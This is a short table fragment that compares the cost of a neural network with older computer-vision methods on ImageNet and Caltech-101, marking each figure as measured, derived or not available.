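| Labelling included, ImageNet contest | No change to the comparison, since both used the same labels | Follows from the contest's design |
| Feature design included | No record of the hours | Cannot be given |
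| Caltech-101, trained from scratch | The network never reached the old score | Measured |
| Caltech-101, pre-training free | 17 minutes for the network, unknown for the older method | Cannot be given |
| Caltech-101, pre-training charged in full | Almost certainly far more | Derived |
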